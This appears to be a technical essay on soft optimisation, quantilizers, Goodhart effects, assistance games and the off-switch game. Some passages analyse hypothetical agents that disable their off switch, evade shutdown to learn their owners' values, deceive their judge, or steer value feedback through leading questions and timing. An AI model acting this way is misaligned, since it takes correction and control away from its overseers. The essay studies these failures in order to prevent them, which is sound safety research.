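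Candidate utility functions agree most where they have been fitted to evidence, which is mostly on familiar plans. They disagree about strange plans, which are far more numerous. Demski expects a strong search to settle on a strange plan that scores higher than any familiar one under most candidates. The same plan may be a disaster under another candidate whose low score is outweighed in the average.

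A commenter on the post objects that disagreement of this kind gives the agent a reason to ask its overseer before acting. The objection is fair for an agent that can learn, but an agent with a frozen φ has nothing to gain from the answer. Demski replies that even for a learning agent, further questions are eventually no longer worth asking, and the agent then maximises whatever mixture is left.

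### How much depends on the tails

There are exact results on how far selection can go wrong when error is independent of true utility. Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V is true utility and X is the error, and suppose the agent picks at random among actions with U ≥ t. As t rises, one of two things can happen.

- If the error has a tail thinner than any exponential, roughly speaking, and true utility has no upper limit, the expected true utility of the selected action grows without limit. Normal and bounded errors qualify.
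- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of true utility is thinner by more than a linear factor, the expected true utility falls back to the average over all actions. Heavy tails here include power laws and log-normal distributions.

When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme selection does not increase true utility, because even larger errors are not much rarer than large ones. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. Very large errors are then so rare that a high total most likely combines some error with some true utility. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², 83 per cent of the errors above 100 are also above 110. Raising the threshold for the total from 100 to 110 then mostly selects for more error, which is much easier to find than more true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso,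 2024) applies the distinction between light and heavy tails to learned reward models.

If the proxy's error is independent of true utility V, selecting for a high score may not help, but it can't make the expected result worse than a random pick. For any given error x, a score of at least t means that V is at least t − x, and setting a minimum for V can't lower its average. If error and true utility are related, selection can do worse than a random pick, even if the proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility.

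Suppose true utility follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero, and the proxy is exact for every good action. For a bad action with true utility v, the proxy's error is equally likely to be v² − v or its negative. The errors average to zero, but a positive error gives a score of v², so an action worth −4 can score 16. Among actions that score at least 16, the bad ones outnumber the good ones by about 80,000 to one, and the average true utility is about −5. Raising the threshold lowers that average further.

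Some dependence of this kind is likely in practice. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge, and if a plan includes deceiving the judge, the deception both makes the plan bad and raises its score. The independent case is therefore a best case for real agents.

Avoiding the highest scores is not always enough either. If the error comes from several heavy-tailed sources with different means, expected true utility can rise and fall several times as the proxy score increases, so a rule that stops short of the maximum might stop at a score where expected true utility is low.

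### Taking the worst case instead

An agent can also use a set of possible utility functions without averaging them. It can score each policy by its lowest expected value under any function in the set, then choose the policy with the highest score. Suppose the robot has to pick one square and stay there, and one function values only the left square while the other values only the right. Going left is worth nothing under the second function, and going right is worth nothing under the first. Tossing a coin has an expected value of half the maximum under both, so an agent using this worst-case rule strictly prefers the coin.

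An agent that maximises an average can't prefer choosing at random among several actions to taking the best of them. The expected utility of the random choice is the average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed that of the best one. An agent that quantilizes but judges itself by an ordinary utility function therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to stop randomising.

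An *infrafunction* describes worst-case preferences. It scores each probability distribution over actions, and a mixture of two distributions scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. Under some technical conditions, every infrafunction is the worst case over some set of utility functions, and every suitable set gives an infrafunction.

Quantilizers come out of this as a special case. Suppose the agent knows only that the proxy's average absolute error under the base distribution γ is at most ε. Its set contains every utility function V with

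Σ γ(a)|U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

To find the worst case for an agent that takes action a with probability Q(a), put the whole error on a single action. This can lower that action's utility by ε/γ(a), which costs the agent εQ(a)/γ(a) on average. The loss is greatest at the action with the highest density ratio, so the worst-case score is

Σ Q(a)U(a) − ε · max Q(a)/γ(a)

If the highest density ratio is 1/q, the agent does best by quantilizing, which gives it the quantilizer's average proxy score minus ε/q. It then picks the q that maximises this value. Carey's guarantee for implicit rewards that are never positive has the same form. Here the hidden part of true utility can also be positive, because ε limits the average size of the errors, so hidden benefits can't cancel out hidden harms.

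Other assumptions about the error lead to other strengths of optimisation. If the designers can bound the average *squared* error, the agent should boost each action in proportion to how far its score exceeds some threshold. If they know that the error is at most ε for every action γ might take, the worst case lowers all scores equally, so the agent should maximise over those actions.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* informally supports the same conclusion. Demski likes that greater certainty about the utility function lets a quantilizer optimise harder, and suspects that any uncertainty at all justifies only limited optimisation. Adversarial Goodhart also seems to call for randomness, because unpredictable choices are often the best defence against an opponent.

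Relying on randomness for safety is uncomfortable, because choosing a plan at random doesn't make it better. A method of limiting optimisation without randomness would also be easier to combine with other parts of an agent. Looking for the worst case is itself a form of maximisation, since it seeks the most damaging utility function, so one strange function in the set can determine the result. If one function rates all trading as a catastrophe, the trading agent may never trade. A compromise would be to assign probabilities to the functions again and guard against only the worst 10 per cent, but it isn't clear that this would limit optimisation in the same way.

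The set of utility functions can also be too small. Neth notes that a set of proxies can miss a feature that matters if nobody can measure it, and taking the worst case over functions that all ignore market health does not protect the market. The quantilizer's set avoids this by including every function within the error bound ε, whatever features the function depends on, but the designers then need to know ε. A theorem shows that an agent with an infrafunction has no incentive to replace it with an ordinary utility function if it updates the infrafunction in a particular way as events unfold, but the theorem does not establish whether ε was right. Gillen's rule for a fixed φ also takes a worst case, and its bound is meant to come from measurements.

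## Choosing how hard to optimise from the reliability of a fixed distribution

The designers of a quantilizer must choose q, but they can't derive it from the 1/q bound on hidden harm alone because, as Gillen points out, they know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. But they may be able to measure how far the proxy tends to be from true utility on ordinary policies. If φ is frozen, they can do this once, before deployment, and use the result to calculate how hard to optimise.

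### From average error to q

The worst-case argument for quantilizing shows that if the proxy's average absolute error under the base distribution γ is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guaranteed true utility is then

1 − q/2 − k/q.

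The term q/2 is the proxy score the agent gives up by not maximising, and k/q is the most it can lose to errors. Lowering q decreases q/2 and increases k/q. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at q = √(2k), which gives a guarantee of 1 − √(2k).

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed true utility | Guarantee from imitating γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.495 |
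| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | just under 0.5 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.999 | just under 0.5 |

Halving q, which adds one bit of selection, requires a proxy with a quarter of the error, so strong optimisation needs an extremely accurate proxy. Gillen suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer as very roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand, if γ models human behaviour. In this example, reaching that level requires a proxy with an average error of one part in two million. Gillen accepts that his own scheme has the same limitation and will strongly restrict what an agent can do until value learning is much better.

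A moderate mistake about k does limited damage. If the designers believe that k is 0.005 and choose q = 0.1, but k is really 0.02, the guarantee is 0.75 instead of the 0.8 they could have had. If k is really 0.1, the guarantee falls to −0.05, which is worthless because the scale starts at 0.

The agent may also be able to do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0.85 on the same scale, an agent with k = 0.02 should do nothing, because acting guarantees only 0.8, but an agent with k = 0.005 should act.

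Jessica Taylor had already proved that a quantilizer is optimal under a bound on average absolute error. Gillen thought the idea was new until he found her proof a few days before publishing. His scheme differs in using a distribution over utility functions, which allows more certainty about some policies than others.

### Gillen's scheme

The scheme assumes a true utility function V, which gives every policy π a value between 0 and 1. For each policy, φ gives a curve over the possible values, and the height of the curve at a value is that value's *density*. The density at the true value is written φ(V(π)|π). A high density there means that the true value was plausible under φ.

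The designers also need a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Here the error is the negative logarithm of the density, a standard loss for training a model that predicts probabilities. The bound is

E_γ[−log φ(V(π)|π)] ≤ B,

where E_γ is the average over policies drawn from γ. It limits how much the truth surprises φ on ordinary policies.

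The scheme extends q to policy distributions that aren't quantilizers by defining 1/q as the highest density ratio of the policy distribution p relative to γ. For an ordinary quantilizer, this gives the usual q. The 1/q bound still holds because its proof used only the cap on the density ratio.

That bound requires a cost that is never negative, and a negative log density can be negative because densities can exceed 1. The scheme therefore adds a constant C:

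E_p[−log φ(V(π)|π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

The formula for C in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* has the wrong sign. It sets C to the minimum negative log density. If that minimum is −1.83, adding C lowers it to −3.66 instead of raising it to zero as intended. C should be the maximum log density, which is +1.83 in this example. Gillen's list of open problems correctly refers to adding the "modal log density", which is the log density at the peak.

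The inequality limits how wrong φ can be on the policies that p selects. It rules out every utility function that would make φ more wrong than this, but doesn't identify the true one. Gillen's agent chooses the p whose average utility is highest under the worst of the remaining functions. It uses φ only to decide which utility functions to guard against, and doesn't average over it.

For example, suppose φ gives each policy a normal curve with centre m(π) and standard deviation σ = 0.064, ignoring the small parts of the curve outside the range from 0 to 1. The peak log density is then 1.83, so C = 1.83. If φ's errors under γ are as large as σ implies, B is −1.33 and B + C is 0.5. With the wrong sign for C, the sum would be −3.16, and at q = 0.16 the inequality would require an average cost below −19, which no utility function can achieve.

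With the right sign, the cost of a policy is (V − m)²/(2σ²), half its squared error measured in units of σ². The average squared error on the selected policies can therefore be at most σ²/q. The most damaging way to use this allowance is to lower every selected policy by the same amount, σ/√q. If the centres are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a quantilizer guarantees

1 − q/2 − σ/√q,

which is highest at q = σ^(2/3). For σ = 0.064 this gives q = 0.16 and a guarantee of 0.76. For σ = 0.008 it gives q = 0.04 and a guarantee of 0.94.

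Gillen says the bound is usually loose, because it allows for φ being as wrong as possible on exactly the policies the agent selects. He defends allowing for this worst case by arguing that harder optimisation selects for upward errors, so the worst case becomes more realistic as q approaches zero.

C also makes the guarantee loose, because the peak log density is large when φ is very confident. Gillen lists this as an open problem. Suppose φ is a thousand times more certain about one rare policy than about the rest. C rises by about 6.9 for every policy, and the guarantee at q = 0.16 falls from 0.76 to about 0.35, although nothing has changed for the policies the agent would select. The designers can avoid this by giving each policy its own constant, equal to the peak log density of that policy's curve. The cost is still never negative, so the 1/q bound still applies, and in this example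 the guarantee returns to 0.76.

### When the highest-scoring policies drop out

If every policy's utility is equally uncertain under φ, as in the example above, the best distribution for a given q is an ordinary quantilizer. A different distribution can be best when the utilities of the top-ranked policies are more uncertain than the rest.

Suppose σ is 0.15 for the 2 per cent of policies with the highest centres and 0.05 for the others. An ordinary 10 per cent quantilizer has an average centre of 0.95, but a fifth of its choices come from the uncertain group. In the worst case, the true utility of those policies is far below their centres, and the guarantee is about 0.70. An agent that skips the uncertain group and samples from the next 10 per cent has a lower average centre, 0.93, but a higher guarantee, about 0.77.

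The basic theory of quantilizers gives no reason to trim the top of the ranking, but φ does here because it indicates which policies are uncertain. If those policies were in the middle of the slice instead, the agent would drop them and keep the top.

Charlie Steiner argued in a comment on the post that, for a given q, the solution is always to keep a subset of the policies, multiply their probabilities under γ by 1/q, and give every other policy probability zero. If the agent gave two policies probabilities strictly between zero and the cap, it could raise its score without changing q by moving some probability from the worse one to the better one.

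Steiner called this argument heuristic, and it has a gap. The set of utility functions the agent guards against depends on p, so moving probability between two policies may change which is worse. Gillen replied that the agent is in effect quantilizing by a lower bound on each policy's value, and that this bound moves when the distribution changes. He thought this explained why only some of the distributions he had computed were ordinary quantilizers.

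For normal curves, and for any φ whose log density is a concave function of utility, the gap can be closed. The argument uses an adversary who picks the true utility function but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of −log φ + C. Each policy then has a *floor*, the lowest possible sum of its utility and the adversary's penalty. For a given q, the guarantee of a distribution p is its average floor minus λ(B + C)/q, maximised over λ. The designers want the highest guarantee, so they can optimise λ and p together. Once λ is at its best value, p must maximise the average floor without exceeding the cap of 1/q, and a quantilizer that ranks policies by their floors does that.

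For normal curves, the floor is the centre minus a penalty proportional to σ² (plus a small term if C is the same for every policy). In the example with an uncertain top 2 per cent, the floors are around 0.28 for the uncertain policies and about 0.8 to 0.9 for the policies the agent keeps.

### Where the bound would come from

Gillen describes generalisation bounds as reasonably easy to get. The designers set aside some labelled examples, called a *validation set*, and measure the average error of φ on them. They then add a margin in case these examples were unusually easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a margin of about 0.015 for 10,000 examples with errors between 0 and 1, at 99 per cent confidence. Even if the measured error is zero, this margin makes k about 0.015 and q about 0.17. Other inequalities give a smaller margin when the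 measured error is very small. If all 10,000 errors are zero, k can be about 0.0005 and q about 0.03.

The log-density error in Gillen's scheme is harder to bound, because it can be arbitrarily large. A φ that is confidently wrong about one policy in a million may score very well on a validation set that doesn't include that policy. The designers can limit the error by mixing a flat curve into φ with a small weight. With a weight of 1 per cent, no single error can exceed 4.6.

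They also have to use the validation set sparingly. If they try 1,000 versions of φ and keep the one with the best validation score, they have optimised against the validation set, and the score will tend to overstate how good that version is. Allowing for 1,000 attempts raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.015 to 0.024.

Without a validation set, the designers can use theoretical bounds, which tend to be much looser. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16 per cent on a classifier's error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when the estimated true error is 1.8 per cent. If k is nine times too high, the q chosen as best in the uniform example is three times larger than necessary.

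For the illustrations in his post, Gillen made up both a φ, with a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) for the value of each policy, and a generalisation bound more than ten times the actual expected loss. The illustrations show what the rule does with a given bound, but they are not evidence that designers could obtain such a bound for human values.

### Errors that the labels share

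A validation set compares φ with human labels, but the guarantee needs a comparison with true utility. If H(π) is the label that people give to policy π and U(π) is the proxy score, then

E_γ|U − V| ≤ E_γ|U − H| + E_γ|H − V|.

The validation set measures the first term on the right. The second term is the average error of the labels. If the same kind of labeller produced both the training and the validation data, this error has no effect on the validation score, and a model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes scores higher for doing so.

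Suppose people label trading strategies by looking at a year of account statements. Two per cent of the strategies under γ sell insurance against market crashes, which brings in steady premiums until a crash wipes out the fund. The labellers see only the premiums and rate each of these strategies 0.9 too high, so the average label error is 0.018. The designers measure k = 0.005 on the validation set, choose q = 0.1 and expect a guarantee of 0.9. With the label error included, k can be as high as 0.023, which lowers the guarantee to 0.72.

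Better training then makes things worse. The designers collect many more labels of the same kind and bring the measured error down to 0.0005. The formula now gives q of about 0.032 and a guarantee of 0.97. But if the insurance strategies have the highest scores, they make up nearly two-thirds of the smaller slice, and the real guarantee is only 0.40. The new labels make φ better at predicting labels but don't reduce the error in the labels themselves, so the agent optimises harder against an error that nobody has measured.

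The designers could estimate the label error by investigating a random sample of strategies in much more depth, for instance by simulating each one through past crashes. If they found the full 0.018, they could add it to the measured 0.0005 and choose q = 0.19, with a guarantee of 0.81. But the investigators may also miss some label errors, which would make the estimate too low.

Training data can cover only outcomes that people can evaluate, a related difficulty that Gillen lists among the scheme's most important problems. He suggests that solutions might resemble the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has studied how people could supervise systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. He also mentions gaining a much better understanding of the assumptions built into a value-learning algorithm before it is given any data.

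Generalisation bounds give no useful information about situations with zero probability in the training distribution. The cap on the density ratio prevents the agent from choosing policies that γ never produces, but the world can still change in ways that give a familiar policy new effects. For example, if an exchange introduces a new kind of contract after deployment, a strategy of buying whatever has risen fastest may have consequences that no validation example covered.

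### Does the worst-case argument justify this rule in particular?

A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objected that almost every sensible *regulariser* (a penalty added to an objective, here for moving away from the base distribution) is optimal for some worst-case problem. Being optimal for one such problem is therefore a weak reason to choose a regulariser. The commenter thought designers should ask which regulariser corresponds to the problem they actually face.

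A result in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) supports the objection. It applies to any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state-action pair, given a mild continuity condition. This includes ordinary reward minus any convex penalty. They prove that the best policy for such an objective is also optimal for a worst-case reward function, and that the penalty determines how far this function may differ from the original reward.

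Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which errors particular penalties protect against. One of them is the KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is a common penalty in reinforcement learning. For a single decision with a penalty of strength 1/β, the agent is protected against every true utility function V that satisfies

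E_γ[exp(β(U − V))] ≤ 1.

This lets us compare the KL penalty with a quantilizer. The proxy can overrate an action a by at most log(1/γ(a))/β under the KL condition, and by at most k/γ(a) under a bound of k on average absolute error. The table uses β = 20 and k = 0.005.

| Probability of the action under γ | Largest overestimate covered by the KL penalty | Largest overestimate covered by the quantilizer |
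|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.115 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 5,000 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, any number above 1 means complete protection. With these settings, the KL penalty covers larger errors on common actions, while the quantilizer allows for a rare catastrophe that gets a perfect score. The quantilizer's assumption seems more appropriate for the trading agent, which might find an unusual way to profit from a crash. For a proxy that is slightly off everywhere, the KL penalty may waste less of the proxy's information.

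Gillen agreed with the general point and replied that the most novel part of his post was showing that his worst-case problem is the one designers want to solve, because its goal is high average utility without selection for upward errors in the proxy. He added that the bound has an intuitive meaning and that designers can determine it without just guessing a number.

The reply is convincing on interpretability, since a limit on how surprising the truth is under φ is easier to interpret than a penalty strength chosen by trial and error. Its claim about guessing is harder to accept, because designers can't detect errors in the labels with a validation set, so they would have to guess how large those errors are.

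The strength of other optimisation methods can also be set from a measured error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse drawing N answers from a language model and keeping the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Their upper bound on the loss relative to a good policy has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/N and another that grows as √N times the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the language model. This is the same trade-off as in the normal-curve example, with N in place of 1/q, and the best N likewise varies with the error to the power −2/3, apart from a logarithmic factor.

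Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N achieves the best possible guarantee in general. A penalty based on the χ² divergence (the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1) achieves it up to a constant factor, provided the penalty has the right strength. The right strength depends on the reward model's error and on how well the base model covers good answers, and they acknowledge that both may be unknown.

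How hard to optimise also depends on how reliability is measured. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and derives a χ² penalty from this definition. Even a high correlation can justify very little optimisation. Suppose a proxy has evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.8 with true utility under γ. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, here about 37 degrees, and in the worst case the angles add. Being in the top 10 per cent by proxy score has a correlation of only 0.52 with that score, or about 59 degrees. The total exceeds 90 degrees, so being in the top 10 per cent could be negatively correlated with true utility, and a 10 per cent quantilizer might do worse than imitating γ. For the top 40 per cent, the total is about 69 degrees, and the quantilizer is sure to beat imitation by at least 0.44 standard deviations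 of true utility.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses an angle, between the proxy reward and the true reward, to decide when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle, it proves that stopping at a certain point prevents the true reward from falling after an initial rise. Stopping early always gives up some proxy reward, and it also gives up true reward if further training would have increased it.

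## What changes when the agent keeps learning values from feedback

Gillen's designers measure the reliability of φ once, before deployment, and the agent keeps any errors they missed. An agent that continues to update φ could still find some of those errors by asking people questions or noticing when they try to stop it. The standard model of such an agent is the *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. The human's utility function scores both players, but only the human knows that function at the start.

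### How the agent learns

The human and the agent begin with the same φ. After each human action, the agent raises the probability of the utility functions that made the action likely and lowers that of the others. For this it needs a *human model*, which gives the probability of each human action under each utility function.

The trading agent gives 70 per cent probability to "only profit matters" and 30 per cent to "a crash would also be a disaster". Suppose it proposes a large bet on falling prices and its owner cancels the trade. If an owner who cares only about profit would cancel 10 per cent of such trades, and one who also fears a crash would cancel 90 per cent, the probability of the second function rises from 30 to 79 per cent. If both kinds of owner would cancel equally often, the distribution φ stays the same. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper, treats it as a distinctive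 feature of assistance games that the robot's beliefs depend on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the human also has a reason to behave informatively, since a better-informed agent is more helpful.

The model leaves out much of the difficulty of communicating values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an efficient solution might be for the human to transmit her utility function to the agent, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. People can't do that, so in practice the outcome depends on the model of the human and on which utility functions φ includes.

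Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, most with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a block-building video game, without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible goals they had. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build little or nothing, because most early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by combining a network that predicts rewards and the human's next actions with a search that uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, the assistant raised the completed share of unfamiliar houses from about 71 to 80 per cent and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions. In one case, the assistant built the walls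 too high, saw the player break one block, and removed the other extra blocks itself.

This is good evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about a very large number of goals, but weak evidence that designers could write down a suitable φ for human values. That is because utility in the Minecraft game depends only on how closely the blocks match a target house, and the test houses come from the same dataset as the training houses. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to repeated games in which the human's hidden preferences change, and provides efficient algorithms with guarantees on total reward.

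### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an agent would let people switch it off. An agent considering an action can act at once, bypassing human control; announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

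0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A human who knows what the action is worth will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent therefore waits. The extra 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly best whenever the human is rational and the agent thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

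The human's decision is valuable because it gives the agent information about true utility. If lightning triggered the switch 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's worth, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

A human who makes mistakes is somewhere between an informed judge and lightning. Suppose the agent now gives the action a 0.99 probability of being good, and the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8. Waiting is worth

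0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4,

so the agent overrides the human. With equal stakes on both sides, it prefers waiting to acting only if it thinks the action is more likely to be bad than the human is to err.

Overriding can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the agent's confidence may be unjustified. If actions it is 99 per cent sure are good turn out good only 60 per cent of the time, overriding earns 2 on average, while waiting earns 5.5. An agent that is too unsure of itself passes up good actions.

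The size of the possible loss also matters. If the bad outcome in the second example is worth −1,000, acting is worth −0.1 and waiting is worth 8.9, so the agent waits even though it is 99 per cent confident. An agent whose φ includes rare disasters will accept much more supervision than one whose φ leaves them out.

When the agent's belief about the action's worth U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

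σ² · E[h′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here h(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope h′ measures how well her decisions track U. A correction is a decision that contradicts the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if those corrections were random. As the agent learns more, σ² shrinks, and the advantage of waiting can become negative if the human makes errors.

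### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes shouldn't wait. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of the user's operating system, either the old or the new. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

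| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the new version agrees and a user with the old version refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant runs code for the old version without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the pair can do, even though the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

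If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could refuse both harmful combinations and raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. Partial improvements are less reliable, and giving the human more information can even make the best agent defer less. Asking for human feedback must also not lower the payoff, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If asking lowered the payoff by 5 in the first off-switch example, waiting would be worth 1 and the agent would act.

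### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the value of its proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to using an agent's uncertainty to control it, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has also defended.

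Suppose an agent sees its owners walking towards the off switch and concludes that its current plan is wrong. Two utility functions remain, equally likely, and the best plan for either is worth 1 on that function and 0 on the other. Following either plan, or splitting resources evenly between them, has an expected value of 0.5. If the owners would achieve 0.7 on the correct function after shutting the agent down, the agent prefers shutdown to these options. But it may be able to evade shutdown, study its owners to learn which function is correct, and then maximise that function. If it expects to identify the right one with 95 per cent probability, this plan is worth 0.95, so the agent prefers it to shutdown.

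Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. It may resist them even earlier if it foresees this learning, because it can already plan on having what it will learn.

One attempted fix is to make the agent believe it can't learn the true utility function by watching people. According to Arbital, this also removes the agent's reason to defer, since it trusted its owners only because their behaviour tracked that function. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either, because it averages out to a single utility function, as any fixed φ does.

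Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent whose φ contains only utility functions that share one mistake. The agent believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It resists shutdown, asks for the colour, and learns the correct answer, but it then makes red paperclips because every utility function it considered was wrong.

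The objection is much weaker if φ includes the true utility function and the human model is right. In that case, an agent with sound beliefs resists shutdown only when it expects shutdown to be worse by its owners' own values. The owners couldn't switch the agent off, but it would do what they want. If the agent is wrong about the effects of a shutdown, it has made a factual error, and more capable agents should make fewer of those. Fully updated deference then combines two dangers, that the prior is bad and that competition favours agents that act effectively over agents with well-calibrated beliefs, so it is not a separate strong argument against utility uncertainty.

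This analysis seems correct, but it doesn't restore the owners' off switch. They want one mainly for when φ is wrong, and a more capable agent won't necessarily help then, because φ and the human model partly determine what the agent counts as a mistake.

A sceptic can therefore doubt the approach even without the problem of fully updated deference. The designers need a prior that gives the true utility function a reasonable probability. They also need a rule for interpreting feedback that leads the agent to that function and that the agent can't manipulate. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that an agent may be uncertain about which utility function a person has without ever considering that the person may not have one.

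Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied to Astral Codex Ten that the paperclip example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips. He argued that an agent with a broad prior would ask before doing anything that might be harmful, and that this includes staying switched on to observe. He also said that if the learned function differed from the true one by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible utility. That is roughly right if 0.1 per cent is the largest error on any outcome, but not if it is only the average error on familiar outcomes.

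Yudkowsky answered, much as Demski does, that a learning agent eventually stops asking and maximises the mean of the remaining utility functions. He expects this mean to be far from human values under any learning rule people can currently state. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, which depends on what the learning converges to.

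On either view, uncertainty supports deference only while the agent expects to learn something from people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a goal so that the agent accepts later changes to it, without relying on uncertainty. This works for any goal, whereas the off-switch result assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another alternative, proposed by Thornley, in which the agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral about how long it runs.

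### Steering the answers

An agent that learns its values can also try to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which utility function is right.

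A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If the answer is "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead judges each future action by the values it will have then, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks.

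Even the corrected agent avoids the question if it already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then be worth 1 and not asking would still be worth 1.5, because its values stay at 50–50 until somebody answers. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to get the same answer. Armstrong lists ways an agent could get the answer it prefers, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until people are tired. A trading agent that does best under "only profit matters" might ask its owner about risk at the end of a very profitable day.

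Armstrong's remedy is *conservation of expected ethics*. No action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give any utility function later. Asking may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider the two answers equally likely before it asks.

This condition has to hold given any fact, as well as overall. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it makes three of the easier thing, which has a 50% chance of being the right one, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the right option is the harder one, the agent will expect only 1, so it would rather not hear this. The overall probabilities stay at 50–50, but the probability that cake is right, given that cakes are easier to make, drops to zero. Armstrong admits that it isn't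 clear how to build an agent that meets the full condition.

He also proposes a simpler design that compensates the agent for changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, it loses the v it expects to get and gains the u it would have expected without the switch. If it expected 1.5 before and expects 1 afterwards, its total becomes 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But the agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

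### Learning that the agent cannot rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for a learning process. The process is *unriggable* if the average utility function the agent expects to end up with does not depend on its policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if the utility function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

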